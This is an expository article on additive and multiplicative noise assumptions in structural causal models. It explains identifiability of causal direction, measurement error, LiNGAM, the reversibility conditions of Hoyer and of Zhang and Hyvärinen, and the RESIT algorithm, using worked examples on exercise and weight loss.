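# Additive and Multiplicative Noise in Causal Models and Causal Representation Learning

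## Structural equations, noise and identifiability

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable in a system. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's direct causes (its parents) and a noise term, which stands for every influence the model leaves out. The idea goes back to the path diagrams that the biologist Sewall Wright drew around 1920 and to the econometrics of the 1930s and 1940s. Causal discovery now relies on these models to infer from data which variables cause which, when all of them are observed. Causal representation learning uses them for a harder problem, in which researchers have to recover both the causal variables and the relations between them from images, gene-expression readings or other raw measurements.

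In the general form of the model, noise can enter an equation in any way. In an additive noise model, a variable equals a function of its parents plus noise. In a multiplicative noise model, it equals a non-zero function of its parents times noise. Both require the noise to be independent of the parents. Without some restriction on how noise enters, we cannot tell from passively collected data on two variables which one is the cause.

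### A model with three variables

Blom, Klimovskaia and colleagues (2018), in *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery*, use a small example in which exercise leads people to burn calories and burning calories leads to weight loss. Call the three variables X, Y and W, measure each as a deviation from its average in some convenient unit, and give them equations with made-up coefficients:

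X = N₁, Y = 2X + N₂, W = 3Y + N₃

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed, each with variance one. N₂ covers whatever else makes people burn more or fewer calories, such as metabolism or a cold house. Researchers call such noise exogenous because its value comes from outside the model. The independence assumption would fail if an omitted factor, such as an illness, affected both calories and weight directly, because N₂ and N₃ would then be dependent. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to its child, here X → Y → W, and researchers usually assume that it contains no loops.

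The equations are assignments, so they run in one direction only. Algebraically, we can rewrite the second as X = (Y − N₂)/2, but burning more calories does not cause anyone to exercise. The difference shows up under an intervention, which replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, call the assumption that the other equations do not change modularity, or independent mechanisms.

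A hard intervention removes a variable's dependence on its parents. If we set Y to 5 for everybody, whatever their exercise, average weight loss becomes 15 and average exercise stays at 0. Among people we merely observe to have Y = 5, average exercise is 2, because exercise is part of the reason they burn that much. A hard intervention can also draw Y at random from a new distribution, as long as that distribution does not depend on X. A soft intervention changes the mechanism but may keep the dependence, as a drug would if it widened the spread of N₂ and left the 2X in place. The model's density factorizes as p(x) p(y | x) p(w | y). A soft intervention on Y replaces p(y | x) with some other q(y | x), and a hard one replaces it with a q(y) that does not depend on x. Some papers call hard and soft interventions "perfect" and "imperfect".

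### Why the general equation leaves direction open

Suppose we cannot intervene and have only a very large sample of pairs (X, Y). The most general model in which X causes Y is Y = f(X, N), where f can be any function and N is independent of X. This model fits every joint distribution of X and Y. So does the reverse model, X = g(Y, M), with M independent of Y. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2012) credit this result to Darmois (1951) in *Identifiability of Causal Graphs using Functional Models*.

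Let F(y | x) be the probability that Y is at most y given X = x, and let N be uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of X. Let f be the conditional quantile function, so that f(x, n) is the smallest y for which F(y | x) is at least n. Then f(x, N) is at most y exactly when N is at most F(y | x), which happens with probability F(y | x) because N is uniform. So f(x, N) has the correct distribution for each x, and the model Y = f(X, N) reproduces the data. This construction doesn't depend on X being the cause, so exchanging X and Y gives a model in which Y is the cause.

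Suppose that exercise X and calorie burning Y each take two values, that half of all people exercise, and that 90% of exercisers and 30% of non-exercisers burn many calories. The forward model draws X by a fair coin and then N uniformly from [0, 1]. An exerciser is a high burner when N exceeds 0.1, and a non-exerciser when N exceeds 0.7. In this population, 60% of people are high burners, and 75% of high burners exercise, compared with 12.5% of low burners. The backward model therefore draws Y first, with a 60% chance of high burning, and then M uniformly from [0, 1]. A high burner exercises when M exceeds 0.25, and a low burner when M exceeds 0.875. Both models yield 45% exercising high burners, 5% exercising low burners, 15% non-exercising high burners and 35% non-exercising low burners, so no sample, however large, can distinguish the two models. *Entropic Causal Inference* (2016) proves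 that models in both directions can reproduce the joint distribution of any pair of discrete variables. N is constructed only to reproduce the distribution, and need not correspond to metabolism or anything else that drives calorie burning.

Statisticians say that the direction is not identifiable in this situation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable when different parameter values always give different distributions of the data. They use a coin as an example. If the parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses give an accurate estimate of it. But if a computer simulates the coin by drawing a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reporting heads when the draw is positive, the chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. Infinitely many pairs (μ, σ) then fit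 the tosses equally well, and neither more tosses nor a better estimator can distinguish them.

Restricting f to a class of functions can make the causal direction identifiable. A backward function always exists, but it may fall outside the class, and then only one direction fits. Peters and colleagues list several classes, including additive noise models, for which this happens except in special cases. The conclusion depends on the restriction being correct. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, makes this dependence explicit by defining a causal quantity as identified, relative to a class of models, if every model in the class that produces the observed distribution gives the same value for it. Enlarging the class can therefore make an identified arrow unidentified, even if the data stay the same.

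### What conditional independences settle

With three or more variables, part of the graph can be recovered without restricting f. In the exercise model, X and W are dependent but become independent given Y, because exercise affects weight only through calories. An algorithm can test for such patterns and discard graphs that contradict them. This requires assuming faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Two causal paths that happen to cancel, for instance, would violate this assumption.

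Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent. The chain X → Y → W, the reversed chain X ← Y ← W and the fork X ← Y → W are equivalent because all three make X and W independent given Y and dependent otherwise. The collider X → Y ← W is not equivalent to them, because it makes X and W independent until one conditions on Y. In general, two loop-free graphs are Markov equivalent when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose two parents are not connected. Conditional independences determine only the equivalence class, so they cannot distinguish X → Y from Y → X when X and Y are dependent.

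Ni uses a three-variable chain of this kind to show why the ambiguity matters. With the coefficients above, the chain implies that one more unit of exercise raises weight loss by 6. But a fork gives exactly the same normal distribution if Y has variance 5, X is 0.4Y plus independent noise of variance 0.2, and W is 3Y + N₃ as before. In the fork, making people exercise has no effect on their weight. Both models are linear with additive normal noise, so additivity alone does not always identify the causal direction.

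### When the causal variables are hidden

Papers on causal representation learning write Z = (Z₁, …, Zₙ) for the hidden causal variables and X for the observed data, so X no longer stands for a cause. They assume X = g(Z), where Z follows a structural causal model and g, the mixing function, is unknown. In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot arm, where Z holds the joint angles and X is a camera image. The standard assumption is that g is smooth and has a smooth inverse on the images it can produce, so each of these images corresponds to exactly one setting of Z.

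The ambiguity about arrows remains, and g adds another. Moran and Aragam point out that, for any invertible function m, the data are equally a function of m(Z), with the mixing function adjusted to undo m. One particularly awkward m turns the causal variables into their own noise terms. Substituting the exercise equations into one another gives N₁ for exercise, 2N₁ + N₂ for calories and 6N₁ + 3N₂ + N₃ for weight loss. Any function of the three causal variables is therefore also a function of three independent variables with no arrows between them. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, call this the spurious ICA solution, after independent component analysis, a family of methods for finding independent sources behind mixed signals.

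This is why the distinction between hard and soft interventions matters. Suppose a second dataset, or environment, comes from a soft intervention that replaces N₂ with some other noise. The spurious solution still fits, because only the distribution of one of its independent variables has changed. A hard intervention on calories, however, stops them from responding to exercise. The spurious solution's second coordinate, calories minus twice exercise, is then correlated with exercise, so its three variables are no longer independent.

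Even good interventions do not allow exact recovery of Z, because g can absorb any reordering or rescaling of the hidden variables. The usual target is therefore identifiability up to permutation and elementwise transformation. A learned representation Ẑ meets it if each coordinate has the form Ẑᵢ = φᵢ(Zⱼ), where every j appears exactly once and each φᵢ is an invertible function of a single variable. A method that returns the logarithm of calories first and the cube of exercise second meets this target, but one that returns exercise plus calories does not, even if no information is lost. von Kügelgen and colleagues also require the learned graph to match the true one after the same permutation, and they prove that interventional data cannot remove the remaining ambiguity when the model and g are otherwise unrestricted.

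Other results target stronger or weaker forms of identifiability. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) distinguishes the target above from affine identifiability, where each φᵢ must be a rescaling plus a shift. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes a weaker, blockwise version, in which the method recovers groups of variables but may mix the variables within each group. Moran and Aragam add that recovering the variables is a separate problem from recovering their graph. Someone who knew the exact distribution of two hidden variables would still face the two-variable problem above.

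Much of the theory uses the score function, the gradient of the log density with respect to the variables: s(z) = ∇ log p(z). (Statisticians also use "score" for a gradient with respect to parameters, which is something else.) Because the density is a product with one factor per variable, the log density is a sum and the score splits into one piece per mechanism. In the exercise model, with lower-case letters for values, its coordinates are:

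- for exercise, −x + 2(y − 2x)
- for calories, −(y − 2x) + 3(w − 3y)
- for weight loss, −(w − 3y)

The expressions in brackets are the noise terms N₂ and N₃. An intervention on calories changes only the factor p(y | x), so it can alter the first two coordinates of the score but never the third. Two different hard interventions on calories give scores that differ only in the second coordinate. Varici and colleagues use this to search for a decoding of the observed data under which the score changes in as few coordinates as possible between paired environments.

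### Noise in the mechanism and noise in the measurement

All the noise discussed so far is part of the causal mechanism. Measurement noise is not, though papers may describe either as additive. Suppose a fitness tracker reports Ỹ = Y + M, where M is its error. A fast metabolism is part of N₂ and affects weight loss, but the tracker's error does not. Blom and colleagues distinguish the two because the effects of unmodelled causes propagate to later variables and measurement error does not.

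Treating measurement error as structural noise breaks the model's assumptions. Substituting the tracker reading into the third equation gives W = 3Ỹ + (N₃ − 3M). The bracketed term now serves as the noise, but it is not independent of the supposed cause Ỹ, because both contain M. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) makes the general point that the equations that hold among the true variables usually fail among the measured ones. Conditional independences can fail too. Exercise and weight loss are independent given true calories but not given the tracker's figure. Blom and colleagues computed the effect for a chain with coefficients 0.6 and 1.2 and unit noise variances. With 100 samples, once measurement error made up more than about 30% of the variance of the middle reading, standard tests would lead the discovery algorithm they studied to draw its arrow backwards,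 from weight loss to calories. At around 25%, the tests would yield a set of independences that no graph satisfies.

Causal representation learning models can include both measurement noise and noise in the causal system. Moran and Aragam write the observed data as f(Z) + ε, where ε is measurement noise, and the hidden variables as linear functions of their parents plus causal noise ν. Von Kügelgen and colleagues, like Varici and colleagues, omit ε, so their mixing is deterministic. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* treats this as a small loss because deconvolution can remove ε beforehand. Given the distribution of ε, deconvolution recovers the distribution of f(Z) from that of the noisy sum, which is enough for theorems about distributions. It does not remove the noise from any single image, and Hyvärinen and colleagues note that with noisy observations,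 even a perfectly known mixing function does not give back the exact hidden values. Assuming an additive ε also does not restrict how one hidden variable causes another, so a model can have additive noise in every pixel and completely general noise in its causal mechanisms.

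## What additive noise assumes

An additive noise model restricts the causal mechanism itself. If Z is a causal variable, observed or hidden, the model is

Z = f(parents of Z) + N,

where f can be any function and N is independent of the parents. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, give every variable in a loop-free graph an equation of this form. Each noise term can have its own distribution, but all of them have to be independent of one another. With a single cause X, the joint density is p(x) p_N(z − f(x)), so a single noise density, shifted by f(x), covers every value of the cause.

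### Independence from the parents and between the noises

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the example of a job-training programme. Suppose earnings equal a function of enrolment plus noise, and the noise includes motivation and prior education. If a lottery decides who enrols, the noise is independent of enrolment. If people decide for themselves, the motivated ones enrol more often and would have earned more anyway, so motivation is a hidden common cause and the independence assumption fails. The assumption can fail even if the average noise is the same for people who enrol and people who don't. For example, if the programme attracts both the best- and the worst-prepared applicants, the averages might match, but the noise would vary more among those who enrol.

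The noise terms also have to be jointly independent, which is a stronger condition. Suppose the lottery-run programme and motivation each affect both earnings and the score on a later skills test, and neither outcome affects the other. The lottery makes each outcome's noise term independent of enrolment, the outcome's only parent in the model. But both noise terms contain motivation, so they depend on each other. Earnings and test scores would then be correlated among people with the same enrolment status, and a researcher who trusted the model would wrongly draw an arrow between them. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters et al., 2013) derives joint independence from causal sufficiency, the assumption that no hidden variable is a common cause of two or more of the observed ones.

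Assuming independent noise terms can restrict a causal model heavily, though statisticians often regard the assumption as mild. Wang and colleagues count the free parameters in a general model, without additivity, whose covariate, treatment and outcome are all binary. Describing how everyone would respond to every setting takes 127 parameters. Assuming no unmeasured confounding between treatment and outcome leaves 123, and assuming independent noise terms leaves 19. Most of the extra constraints link the same person's responses in situations that can't both occur, so even a randomised experiment can't test them.

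### A shift and nothing else

Independent additive noise restricts the distribution of a variable Z given its parents, which independent noise alone doesn't do. The parents can move the distribution up or down, but they can't change its spread, skew or tails. If the 90th percentile lies 3 units above the median for one setting of the parents, it does so for every setting. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) plot this in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* for Z = tanh(X) + N, where N has a standard deviation of 0.5. The centre levels off near −1 and 1, while the shape stays the same for every value of X.

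Hoyer and colleagues checked the assumption on real data by regressing the effect on the cause and testing whether the residuals were independent of the cause. For the Old Faithful geyser, the length of an eruption predicts the wait until the next one, and the test detected no dependence (p = 0.5). For abalone, a shellfish, they regressed shell length on age. The variance of length depends on age, so the assumption is false, but the test on 500 shells did not detect this (p = 0.19). For altitude and average temperature at 349 German weather stations, p was 0.017, which would be a rejection at the 2% level they used in their simulations. So a dataset can pass because it is too small to show the violation, and altitude and temperature, which people often use to illustrate the model, may fit it only roughly.

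### One measurement scale

If Z = f + N, then exp(Z) = exp(f) × exp(N), and the noise has become multiplicative. The same problem arises for any curved change of scale. Let h be a smooth increasing function and suppose that h(Z) is also a function of the parents plus independent noise. An increasing function carries each percentile of Z to the same percentile of h(Z), so

h(f + n) = g(f) + m(n)

for every value f of the parents' contribution and every percentile n of the noise. If f and n both vary continuously, we can differentiate once with respect to each. The right-hand side becomes zero and the left-hand side becomes h″(f + n), so h must be a straight line. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves additive noise, and taking logarithms doesn't.

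A method that relies on additivity can fail badly when the noise isn't additive on the scale of the data. *Optimization-Free Topological Sort for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports a test of one such method with 50 variables and 5,000 samples. On additive data, the method's graphs differed from the true ones by about 4 arrows on average and included 95% of the true arrows. When the equations cubed each variable after adding the noise, the graphs differed by about 94 arrows and included 3% of the true ones. Taking the cube root of every variable would have restored an additive noise model.

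How plausible the assumption is depends on what Z measures. It fits a thermometer well if the error has the same spread at 5 degrees as at 50, since the reading equals the temperature plus independent noise. The model must treat the reading as a separate variable, not as a proxy for the temperature. But some temperature sensors are less precise at higher values, so *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark that tests causal discovery on time series under 33 kinds of violated assumption, includes noise that grows with the signal.

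Additive noise suits a probability poorly because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. If f ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, N can never exceed 0.1 in either direction, since its distribution can't depend on f. This excludes normally distributed noise. The log-odds, log(Z/(1 − Z)), can take any real value, so additive noise is possible there. Log-odds noise of plus or minus 0.5 turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.62 or 0.38, but it turns 0.953 into 0.971 or 0.924, a smaller and lopsided spread.

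For counts, the standard model is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. When the parents raise the mean from 4 to 100, the standard deviation rises from 2 to 10, so the parents do more than shift the distribution. Ni reviews methods for such data that rely on the relation between mean and variance instead of additivity. An additive model can suit some counts, though. The number of diners in a restaurant is the number of bookings plus the number of walk-ins, and the two may be independent as long as the restaurant doesn't fill up. *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2009) extends additive noise models to discrete variables and proves that they usually fit in only one direction there too.

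If the noise in income given schooling is additive at all, it is additive in log income. In a made-up example, people with 10 years of schooling typically earn 20,000 and each further year adds 10%, so people with 16 years typically earn about 35,400. Luck that raises income by half adds 10,000 for the first group and 17,700 for the second, but it adds 0.41 to log income for both. This is one reason economists usually model log earnings. But the logarithm of zero income is undefined, and a change of scale can't remove a hidden common cause of schooling and income, such as family background.

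### The free constant

Even on the right scale, the data don't determine f and N completely, because f + N = (f + c) + (N − c) for any constant c. Suppose a person who doesn't exercise burns 1,800 calories a day on average. We can put the 1,800 in the function or in the noise without changing any prediction. Researchers usually require N to average zero, which makes f the average of Z given its parents. Mooij and colleagues show that this requirement loses no generality. If the original noise has mean ν, the regression returns f + ν and leaves residuals N − ν, which are just as independent of the parents. The constant is the only ambiguity, and it cancels out of every causal effect f(x′) − f(x). If the noise is so heavy-tailed that it has no mean, one can fix its median instead.

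### Why expect noise to add?

The assumption that noise is normal is usually defended by treating the noise as a sum of many small influences, which the central limit theorem makes approximately normal. Chernozhukov (2006), in lecture notes on econometrics, names Trygve Haavelmo's 1944 article on probability in economics as a prominent source of this argument. He adds that Gauss, in 1809, instead started from least squares and constructed the error distribution for which it gives the most probable estimate.

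The central limit theorem requires many contributions that are independent of one another, as Quanta Magazine's *The Math That Explains Why Bell Curves Are Everywhere* (2026) explains. Even when it applies, it supports the normal distribution better than it supports additivity, because it starts from influences that add up. If they multiply instead, their logarithms add and the noise is multiplicative. Additive noise requires less of the omitted causes than this defence assumes. They can combine with each other in any way, as long as they don't interact with the parents. If a fast metabolism increases the calories burned per hour of exercise, the model fails, however many small influences make up the rest. The defence is also awkward for causal discovery because it leads to normal noise, and normal noise with a linear f is the one familiar case in which additivity doesn't reveal direction.

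Wang and colleagues also object that leaving out an intermediate variable can make the noise non-additive. In the exercise model, where Y = 2X + N₂ and W = 3Y + N₃, leaving out Y gives W = 6X + (3N₂ + N₃), which still has additive noise. But if W = Y² + N₃, leaving out Y gives W = 4X² + 4XN₂ + N₂² + N₃, and the term 4XN₂ makes the spread of W depend on X. Most causal paths have intermediate steps that nobody measured, so they suggest treating additive noise models as approximations. I think this is the most serious problem for nonlinear additive noise models, since one that is exactly right for a set of variables will usually be wrong for a subset of them.

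Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, offer a different defence, and they grant that many mechanisms in nature are not additive. Suppose the data fit an additive noise model from X to Y, but Y is really the cause. The joint density satisfies log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p_N(y − f(x)). Differentiating twice in y gives the second derivative of log p_N, and differentiating once in x and once in y gives the same quantity times −f′(x). Writing p(x, y) as p(y) p(x | y) then yields

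(log p(y))″ = −∂²/∂y² log p(x | y) − (1/f′(x)) ∂²/∂x∂y log p(x | y).

If Y is the cause, p(y) is its distribution and p(x | y) is the mechanism that produces X. The equation holds for every x, so we can pick one value x₀ where f′ isn't zero. The mechanism, together with x₀, f′(x₀) and the slope of log p(y) at one point, then determines the whole distribution of the cause. That would be a strange coincidence if the distribution and the mechanism had arisen independently. Janzing and Steudel compare it to finding the same elaborate pattern on T-shirts from two companies. We would not believe that the designers had come up with it separately.

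They measure the coincidence with Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. The information that two objects share is the sum of their separate complexities minus the complexity of the pair. Up to a constant, the information shared by p(y) and p(x | y) is at least

K(p(y)) − K(y₀, slope of log p at y₀) − K(x₀, f′(x₀)).

The bound is large only if the distribution of Y is complex. A normal distribution takes two numbers to describe, so the bound is too small to be useful when Y is normal. That is the correct result, because a linear Gaussian model fits in both directions. No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate the bound for a given dataset, and Janzing and Steudel estimate it only for typical members of families of distributions. The argument also fails if someone adjusts the cause to suit the mechanism, as a doctor does when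 setting doses based on how patients respond.

So the argument supports inferring causal direction from a good additive fit, but it doesn't show that such fits are common. Mooij and colleagues treat the inference as an empirical assumption. On 100 real pairs of variables with known causal direction, one of the best methods based on it was right 63% of the time (±10 points), compared with 50% for guessing.

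### Special cases and where they came into use

In a linear model, f is a weighted sum of the parents. If the noise is normal, this is the linear Gaussian model, as in the exercise example. If every noise term is non-normal, it is the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM), which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006. In LiNGAM, the data determine the whole graph. Ni cautions that when the noise is close to normal, a finite sample may give little information about causal direction.

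The equal-variance Gaussian model keeps normal noise but gives every noise term the same variance, which also makes the graph identifiable. The exercise model meets this condition because all three of its noise variances are one. The fork that produced the same data needed variances of 5, 0.2 and 1, so the condition excludes it. But whether a model meets the condition depends on the units. Recording the burned energy in kilojoules instead of kilocalories multiplies the variance of N₂ by about 17.5 without changing what causes what. Peters and colleagues conclude that the result can't sensibly be used in many applications.

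The causal additive model is additive in the parents P₁, P₂, … as well as in the noise, so f = f₁(P₁) + f₂(P₂) + …. This makes f much easier to estimate when a variable has many parents, but it excludes interactions between them. For example, the model can't represent a fertiliser that helps a crop only when there is enough water, though a general additive noise model can.

Linear models with additive noise have long been used in agriculture and the social sciences, and they remain popular in econometrics, sociology and psychology. Researchers in these fields typically used prior knowledge to propose a few structures, then compared how well they fitted the data. According to Hoyer and colleagues, people use linear models because they are well understood and easy to work with, not necessarily because people believe the relationships are linear. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, took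 up nonlinear additive noise in 2008 because they thought the restriction could reveal causal direction. In 2023, Jiang and Shimizu applied a time-series version of LiNGAM to the links between currency, stock and bond markets in Japan and the United States.

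## Why additive noise can reveal causal direction

An additive noise model reveals which variable is the cause when no additive noise model in the opposite direction produces the same data. Whether such a reverse model exists depends jointly on the function, the distribution of the cause and the distribution of the noise.

### One model that reverses and one that doesn't

Let X be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = 0.8X + N, where N is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.36 and is independent of X. The variance of Y is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. If we regress X on Y, the slope is 0.8 again and the residual is

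M = X − 0.8Y = 0.36X − 0.8N.

M has variance 0.36, and its covariance with Y is 0.36 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.36 = 0. Since M and Y are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent. So X = 0.8Y + M is also an additive noise model, with the same slope and noise variance as the true one, and the two directions cannot be told apart with any amount of data.

For most other distributions, zero covariance does not imply independence. Suppose that X is uniform on [−1, 1], N is uniform on [−0.5, 0.5] and Y = X + N. Given X, Y is uniform on an interval of width 1 centred on X. Given Y, the width of the interval containing X varies. If Y = 0, X can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, but if Y = 1, X must lie between 0.5 and 1. A reverse model X = g(Y) + M, with M independent of Y, would require the same width for every value of Y, so no function g works.

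In the 1950s, Darmois and Skitovich proved a theorem that determines when a linear model can be reversed. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that has a non-zero weight in both sums must be normal. Suppose that Y = aX + N, with a ≠ 0 and N independent of X, and that X = bY + M also fits, with M independent of Y. Then Y and M = (1 − ab)X − bN are two such sums. Both weights in M must be non-zero, because otherwise M would be a multiple of X or N alone and would depend on Y. X and N must therefore both be normal, so a linear reverse model is impossible if either the cause or the noise is non-normal.

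Shimizu and colleagues extend this to any number of variables with LiNGAM, showing that the data determine the whole graph. To prove it, they substitute the equations into one another to write each variable as a weighted sum of independent noise terms, then use independent component analysis to recover the weights.

### The condition for a reverse model

Hoyer and colleagues proved in 2008 that a nonlinear function can also break the symmetry, even when the cause and the noise are both normal. Write ξ for the log density of the cause and ν for the log density of the noise. If Y = f(X) + N, then

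log p(x, y) = ξ(x) + ν(y − f(x)).

Suppose that a reverse model X = g(Y) + M fits as well, and write η and μ for the log densities of Y and M. Then log p(x, y) = η(y) + μ(x − g(y)), and its second derivatives are

- ∂²/∂x² log p = μ″(x − g(y))
- ∂²/∂x∂y log p = −μ″(x − g(y)) g′(y)

Dividing the first by the second gives −1/g′(y), so if a reverse model exists, this ratio can't depend on x.

The true model gives another expression for the same ratio:

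−f′ + ν′f″/(ν″f′) − ξ″/(ν″f′),

where we evaluate f and ξ at x, and ν at y − f(x). Setting its derivative with respect to x to zero and rearranging gives the differential equation of Hoyer and colleagues:

ξ‴ = ξ″(f″/f′ − ν‴f′/ν″) − 2ν″f″f′ + ν′f‴ + ν′ν‴f″f′/ν″ − ν′(f″)²/f′.

A reverse model can exist only if this equation holds wherever ν″f′ is not zero, so the direction is identifiable if the equation fails at any such point. The derivation assumes that the densities and functions are smooth and that the noise density is positive everywhere. The uniform example doesn't meet these conditions, so it needed a separate argument.

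With normal noise, we can read the answer off the ratio itself. If the noise has variance σ², the ratio becomes

−f′ + (y − f)f″/f′ + σ²ξ″/f′.

Here y appears only in the product y × f″/f′, so the ratio is independent of x only if f″/f′ is constant. If that constant is zero, f is a straight line and the rest of the condition makes ξ″ constant, so X is normal, as in the opening example. If the constant isn't zero, f is an exponential curve, and the condition makes the log density of X rise without limit in one direction, which is impossible for a probability density. So when the noise is normal, any smooth f that isn't a straight line makes the direction identifiable, whatever the distribution of the cause.

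### Why reversible models are exceptional

If we fix the function, the noise distribution and one value of y, the equation has the form ξ‴ = Gξ″ + H, where G and H are known functions of x. Choosing ξ, ξ′ and ξ″ at a single point then determines ξ everywhere. Peters and colleagues conclude that the cause distributions that permit a reverse model lie in a three-dimensional space, whereas the space of all continuous distributions has infinitely many dimensions.

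I don't think this argument is very reassuring in practice, because it is based on the range of possible distributions and not on how often each occurs. A normal cause with a linear effect and normal noise is in the exceptional set, and the central limit theorem is a reason to expect roughly that case. A model just outside the set is identifiable in theory, but identifying it may take an enormous sample.

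Zhang and Hyvärinen (2009), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, worked out which models can be reversible. They did this for a broader class, in which an invertible function may distort the output after the noise enters, and their list covers additive noise models as a special case. It has five classes and uses three unfamiliar families of distributions:

- A density is log-mix-lin-exp if its logarithm is an exponential function plus a linear one: c₁e^(c₂v) + c₃v + c₄, with c₁ < 0 and c₂c₃ > 0.
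- A generalized mixture of two exponentials has a density proportional to (c₁e^(c₂v) + c₃e^(c₄v))^c₅. The logistic distribution is an example.
- A density is asymptotically exponential if the slope of its logarithm approaches a non-zero constant, either at one end (one-sided) or at both ends (two-sided).

| Class | Noise | Cause | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | normal | normal | linear |
| II | log-mix-lin-exp | log-mix-lin-exp | linear |
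| III | log-mix-lin-exp | one-sided asymptotically exponential, but not log-mix-lin-exp | strictly rising or falling, with a slope that approaches zero at one end |
| IV | log-mix-lin-exp | generalized mixture of two exponentials | as in class III |
| V | generalized mixture of two exponentials | two-sided asymptotically exponential | as in class III |

Every reversible model belongs to one of these classes, but not every model in them is reversible. The direction is guaranteed to be identifiable if the noise comes from any other family, such as Student's t distribution, or if the function isn't invertible. For example, if Y = X² + N with little noise, X is near 2 or −2 when Y is 4 and near 0 when Y is 0. An additive noise model from Y to X would require these two distributions of X to differ only by a shift, which is impossible because one has two clusters and the other has one.

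Class II sounds contrived, but a simple example belongs to it. Let A and B be independent waiting times with the same exponential distribution, and let X = log A, N = log B and Y = −X + N. Then Y = log(B/A). For two such waiting times, the total A + B is independent of the ratio B/A, so M = log(A + B) is independent of Y. Since A = (A + B)/(1 + B/A), we get

X = −log(1 + e^Y) + M,

which is an additive noise model from Y to X. If we change the coefficient of X from −1 to −2 and leave the distributions alone, the reverse model disappears. Peters and colleagues describe the general version of this example and the exact relation between coefficient and distributions that it requires.

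The example also shows a limit of the linear non-Gaussian result. The forward model is linear and none of its variables is normally distributed, so the direction is identifiable among linear models by the theorem of Shimizu and colleagues. But the reverse model has a curved function, so a researcher who allows curved functions cannot tell the direction.

### More than two variables

With more variables, it is tempting to check each arrow separately, by asking whether its function, the distribution of the parent and the noise belong to an exceptional class. Peters and colleagues show that this isn't enough. In their example, which I have given the numbers of the opening model, X₁ is uniform on [0, 1] and

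X₂ = f₂(X₁) + N₂, X₃ = f₃(X₁) + 0.8X₂ + N₃,

where N₂ and N₃ are normal with variances 1 and 0.36. X₂ is generally not normal, because it mixes normal distributions with different means. So the arrow from X₂ to X₃, with its linear effect and normal noise, looks identifiable on its own. But among cases with the same X₁, X₂ is normal with variance 1, and X₃ is 0.8X₂ plus a constant plus normal noise with variance 0.36. That is the opening example with shifted means, and it reverses. The equations

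X₃ = f₃(X₁) + 0.8f₂(X₁) + M₃, X₂ = 0.8X₃ + 0.36f₂(X₁) − 0.8f₃(X₁) + M₂

give exactly the same joint distribution with the arrow pointing from X₃ to X₂.

The remedy is to impose the two-variable condition on conditional distributions. For each arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ, every set of variables that includes the other parents of Xⱼ and none of its descendants must have some value at which the conditional distribution of Xᵢ, the function and the noise don't satisfy the differential equation. Peters and colleagues prove that the joint distribution then determines the whole graph, provided that each function depends on all of its arguments. They suppose that two different graphs fit the distribution and show that some arrow between two variables, L and Y, must then have opposite directions in the two graphs. With suitable other variables held fixed, one graph gives an additive noise model from Y to L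 and the other gives one from L to Y, which the two-variable theorem excludes.

The condition is easy to meet with normal noise, since it holds if every function is nonlinear in each of its parents, unlike in the example above, where X₃ is linear in X₂. The theorem does not require faithfulness, which methods based on conditional independence need, so the graph remains identifiable even if two causal paths cancel exactly. It still requires a graph without cycles and no hidden common causes.

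### Regressing and testing the residuals

The most direct way to use these results is to run a residual test twice, first with X as the supposed cause and then with Y. Hoyer and colleagues applied this test to the geyser and abalone data, measuring dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC can detect any kind of relation between two variables, whereas correlation detects only linear ones.

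Even when the model is correct, however, errors in the fitted curve can make the estimated residuals depend on X, so a test with the usual threshold may reject the correct model too often. Mooij and colleagues know of no threshold that provably fixes this. They instead assume that an additive noise model fits in exactly one direction, and choose the direction in which the residuals are less dependent on the supposed cause. They prove that this procedure finds the right direction as the sample grows, if the regression method converges to the true curve.

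Some versions compare entropies, which measure how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting f(X) from Y doesn't change the joint entropy of X and Y. The entropy of X plus the entropy of the residual therefore equals that joint entropy plus the mutual information between X and the residual, which measures their dependence. The direction with the smaller sum has the less dependent residual.

For larger graphs, Peters and colleagues propose RESIT, an algorithm that repeatedly looks for a leaf (or sink), a variable with no children. If we regress a leaf on all the other variables, the residual is its own noise term, which is independent of them. RESIT therefore regresses each variable on all the others, treats the one with the least dependent residuals as a leaf, removes it and repeats. This gives a causal order, and a final pass deletes unnecessary arrows. With perfect regressions and independence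 tests, RESIT always finds the right graph, and the number of tests grows only with the square of the number of variables. Checking every graph would be impractical, since seven variables already allow more than a billion loop-free graphs.

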